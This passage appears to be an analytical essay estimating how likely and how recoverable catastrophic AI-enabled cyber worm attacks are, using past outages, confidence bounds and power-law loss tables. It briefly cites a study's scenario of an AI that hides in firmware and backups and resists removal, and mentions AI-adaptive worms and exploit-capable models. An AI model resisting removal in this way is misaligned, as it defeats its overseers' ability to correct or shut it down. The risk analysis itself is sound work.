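Past attacks suggest a similar starting estimate. Halstead and Righetti count two worm attacks since 2009 that cost at least $1 billion, of which only NotPetya reached $10 billion. One attack of that size in about 16 years implies a chance of roughly 6 percent a year.

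The year 2026 matched neither assumption. AI improved a great deal, and when Halstead and Righetti finished their report, they did not think the version with elite exploits had arrived, because Anthropic had not publicly released Mythos without strong safeguards. So even if 2026 ends without such a worm, neither forecast will have been tested as stated.

The median expert in the survey expected AI to reach the elite-exploit level in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. After Mythos, Halstead and Righetti called both dates conservative. People who forecast cyber damage from AI have therefore underestimated how quickly AI would improve, which is a reason to take the higher damage estimates more seriously.

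The same people gave only about a 0.1 percent chance to worm damage of $1 trillion to $10 trillion in 2026, assuming no further progress in AI. There are good arguments that human attackers with better AI would also fall short of $1 trillion a year. Losses on that scale would threaten technology companies worth many trillions of dollars, which would then spend heavily on defence. Many organisations have also put off cheap security improvements because attacks have cost them little so far. These arguments are better at ruling out years of steady losses, which give defenders time to adapt, than a single attack prepared in secret. They also allow for losses of $10 billion to $100 billion a year.

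The philosopher William MacAskill puts the chance that humanity would eventually regain today's technology at well over 95 percent, even after a disaster far worse than any cyberattack, one that killed 99.9 percent of people. Nobody can test this estimate, and "eventually" could mean centuries. By this standard, a country that got its electricity back after 50 years would have recovered, even if most of the people who lost it had died by then.

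### What 30 recoveries can show

Suppose that 30 severe outages have happened and society regained the lost function every time. If the chance of permanent loss were p in each case, the chance of 30 recoveries in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰. To find the highest p that fits the record reasonably well, statisticians usually ask when such a run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

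The record is consistent with a risk of permanent outage anywhere from zero to about 10 percent per severe outage. The upper figure is an approximate 95 percent confidence bound, found by dividing 3 by the number of cases when all of them ended in recovery. It doesn't mean that one severe outage in ten is likely to be permanent. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 recoveries with no permanent outage.

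The count of 30 is reasonable. It includes Johansmeyer's 24 events, the New York Stock Exchange's closure in 1914, three Irish bank closures, the disruption after September 11 and Puerto Rico's blackout. But most of these events were never likely to end a society's ability to do anything. An email worm that inconvenienced office workers in 2003 is a weak test, and so is a closure that the people in charge could end when they chose. If only six of the 30 were real tests, the upper bound rises to 39 percent.

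Counting past recoveries can't rule out a permanent loss. Knowing why each system recovered is much stronger evidence, because people can check in advance for surviving copies of data and undamaged neighbours.

### How quickly large losses become rare

The record can also be extended to losses larger than any seen so far. Many kinds of disaster roughly follow a power law, in which the chance of a loss of at least x is

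P(loss ≥ x) = P(loss ≥ x₀) × (x₀ ÷ x)^α

Here x₀ is a loss whose frequency is known, and the exponent α determines how quickly larger losses become rare. If α is 1, a loss ten times as large is ten times as rare. If α is 0.7, it is only about five times as rare, because 10^0.7 is about 5. Starting from NotPetya, with a 6 percent chance each year of losing at least $10 billion, the formula gives:

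| Loss of at least | Yearly chance if α = 1 | Yearly chance if α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 6% | 6% |
| $100 billion | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| $1 trillion | 0.06% | 0.24% |
| $10 trillion | 0.006% | 0.05% |

For losses between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, this comes to 0.05 percent a year with the higher exponent and 0.19 percent with the lower. The survey's answer of about 0.1 percent falls between them, so it isn't obviously alarmist.

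The calculation also bears on a disagreement within the survey. Respondents' estimates implied that worms would cause an average of $10 billion to $15 billion in damage a year, while the attacks since 2009 averaged about $1 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti found the higher figures implausible. But with an exponent of 0.7, attacks costing between $10 billion and $10 trillion would cause an average of about $10 billion in damage a year, and with an exponent of 1, about $4 billion. Most of that damage would come from attacks so rare that probably none would occur in 16 years. We would expect a quiet record in either case, so we can't conclude from it that the respondents were wrong.

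Nobody knows the exponent of the power law for losses from cyber events. In Johansmeyer's list, 24 events cost more than $800 million, 10 cost more than $8 billion and none cost more than $80 billion. The drop from 24 to 10 suggests an exponent of about 0.4, which would make trillion-dollar losses fairly common, but with that exponent, about four events should have cost more than $80 billion. Very large losses are probably rarer than a power law predicts, perhaps because defenders react, and the list probably omits many small events and overstates the cost of some large ones.

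A power law of dollar losses also doesn't measure whether societies recover. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a study of how people might lose control of AI, cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the world $15 trillion. That is more than the largest loss in the table, yet societies kept their power grids, banks and governments.

The same study shows how much a cost estimate depends on the comparison chosen. For an AI that hides in firmware and backups and resists removal, it bases the estimate on the damage Hurricanes Sandy and Maria would have done if each had struck the whole United States. Maria's damage equaled 87 percent of Puerto Rico's yearly output, but much of it was to buildings and power lines, which malware usually leaves intact.

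### Is the past a fair comparison?

People tend to write about recoveries, while failed firms and slow repairs may leave little trace. This is a serious problem for estimates of how often firms fail or how long repairs take, but a smaller one for claims about whole societies. Historians and neighbouring governments would have noticed if a country had permanently lost its banking system to a computer failure, and only a disaster that left no survivors could go entirely unrecorded.

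Past attackers have often had reasons to limit the damage. Criminals want their victims to stay in business long enough to pay, and states usually stop short of provoking a war. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models a state-level attack on the American grid in which the attacker cuts off about 1 million customers and deliberately avoids damage that would make retaliation certain. CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* reports that Chinese hackers have gained access to critical American systems without causing outages. It also reports that the United States turned power off and on in Venezuela in January 2026, during the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro. The United States apparently intended that outage to be temporary.

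If restraint explains the small losses, we can infer little from the record about what an unrestrained attacker could do. AI might make such attackers a threat again. Halstead and Righetti point out that individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, until better security made this too difficult for them. Fourteen of Johansmeyer's 24 events happened in the seven years from 1998 to 2004, or two a year, and a return to that rate would be a large increase.

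Some attackers in the record did want destruction, including those behind NotPetya and the attacks on Kyivstar and Ukraine's state registers. Ukrainians restored the phone network and the registers within about a month, even under bombardment. But Ukraine had foreign help and years of practice, and it is only one country. Its experience shows that a determined state can fail to cause permanent damage, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if Ukraine's helpers were attacked at the same time.

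AI may also change how attacks work, which would make past frequencies out of date. According to Surnow, the time between the public disclosure of a software flaw and its use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. Scientific American describes a worm that researchers built in an isolated test environment. Earlier worms followed fixed instructions, but this one used AI to adapt to each computer it reached. Such a worm might spread despite the differences between companies' software that have limited earlier attacks.

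This is a strong reason not to rely on the figure of 6 percent a year for large attacks. It matters less for recovery, because even a worm that learns can't reach a disconnected copy. The clearest warning that AI had also changed recovery would be an attack after which people had clean copies, working equipment and enough staff but still could not keep a repaired system running.
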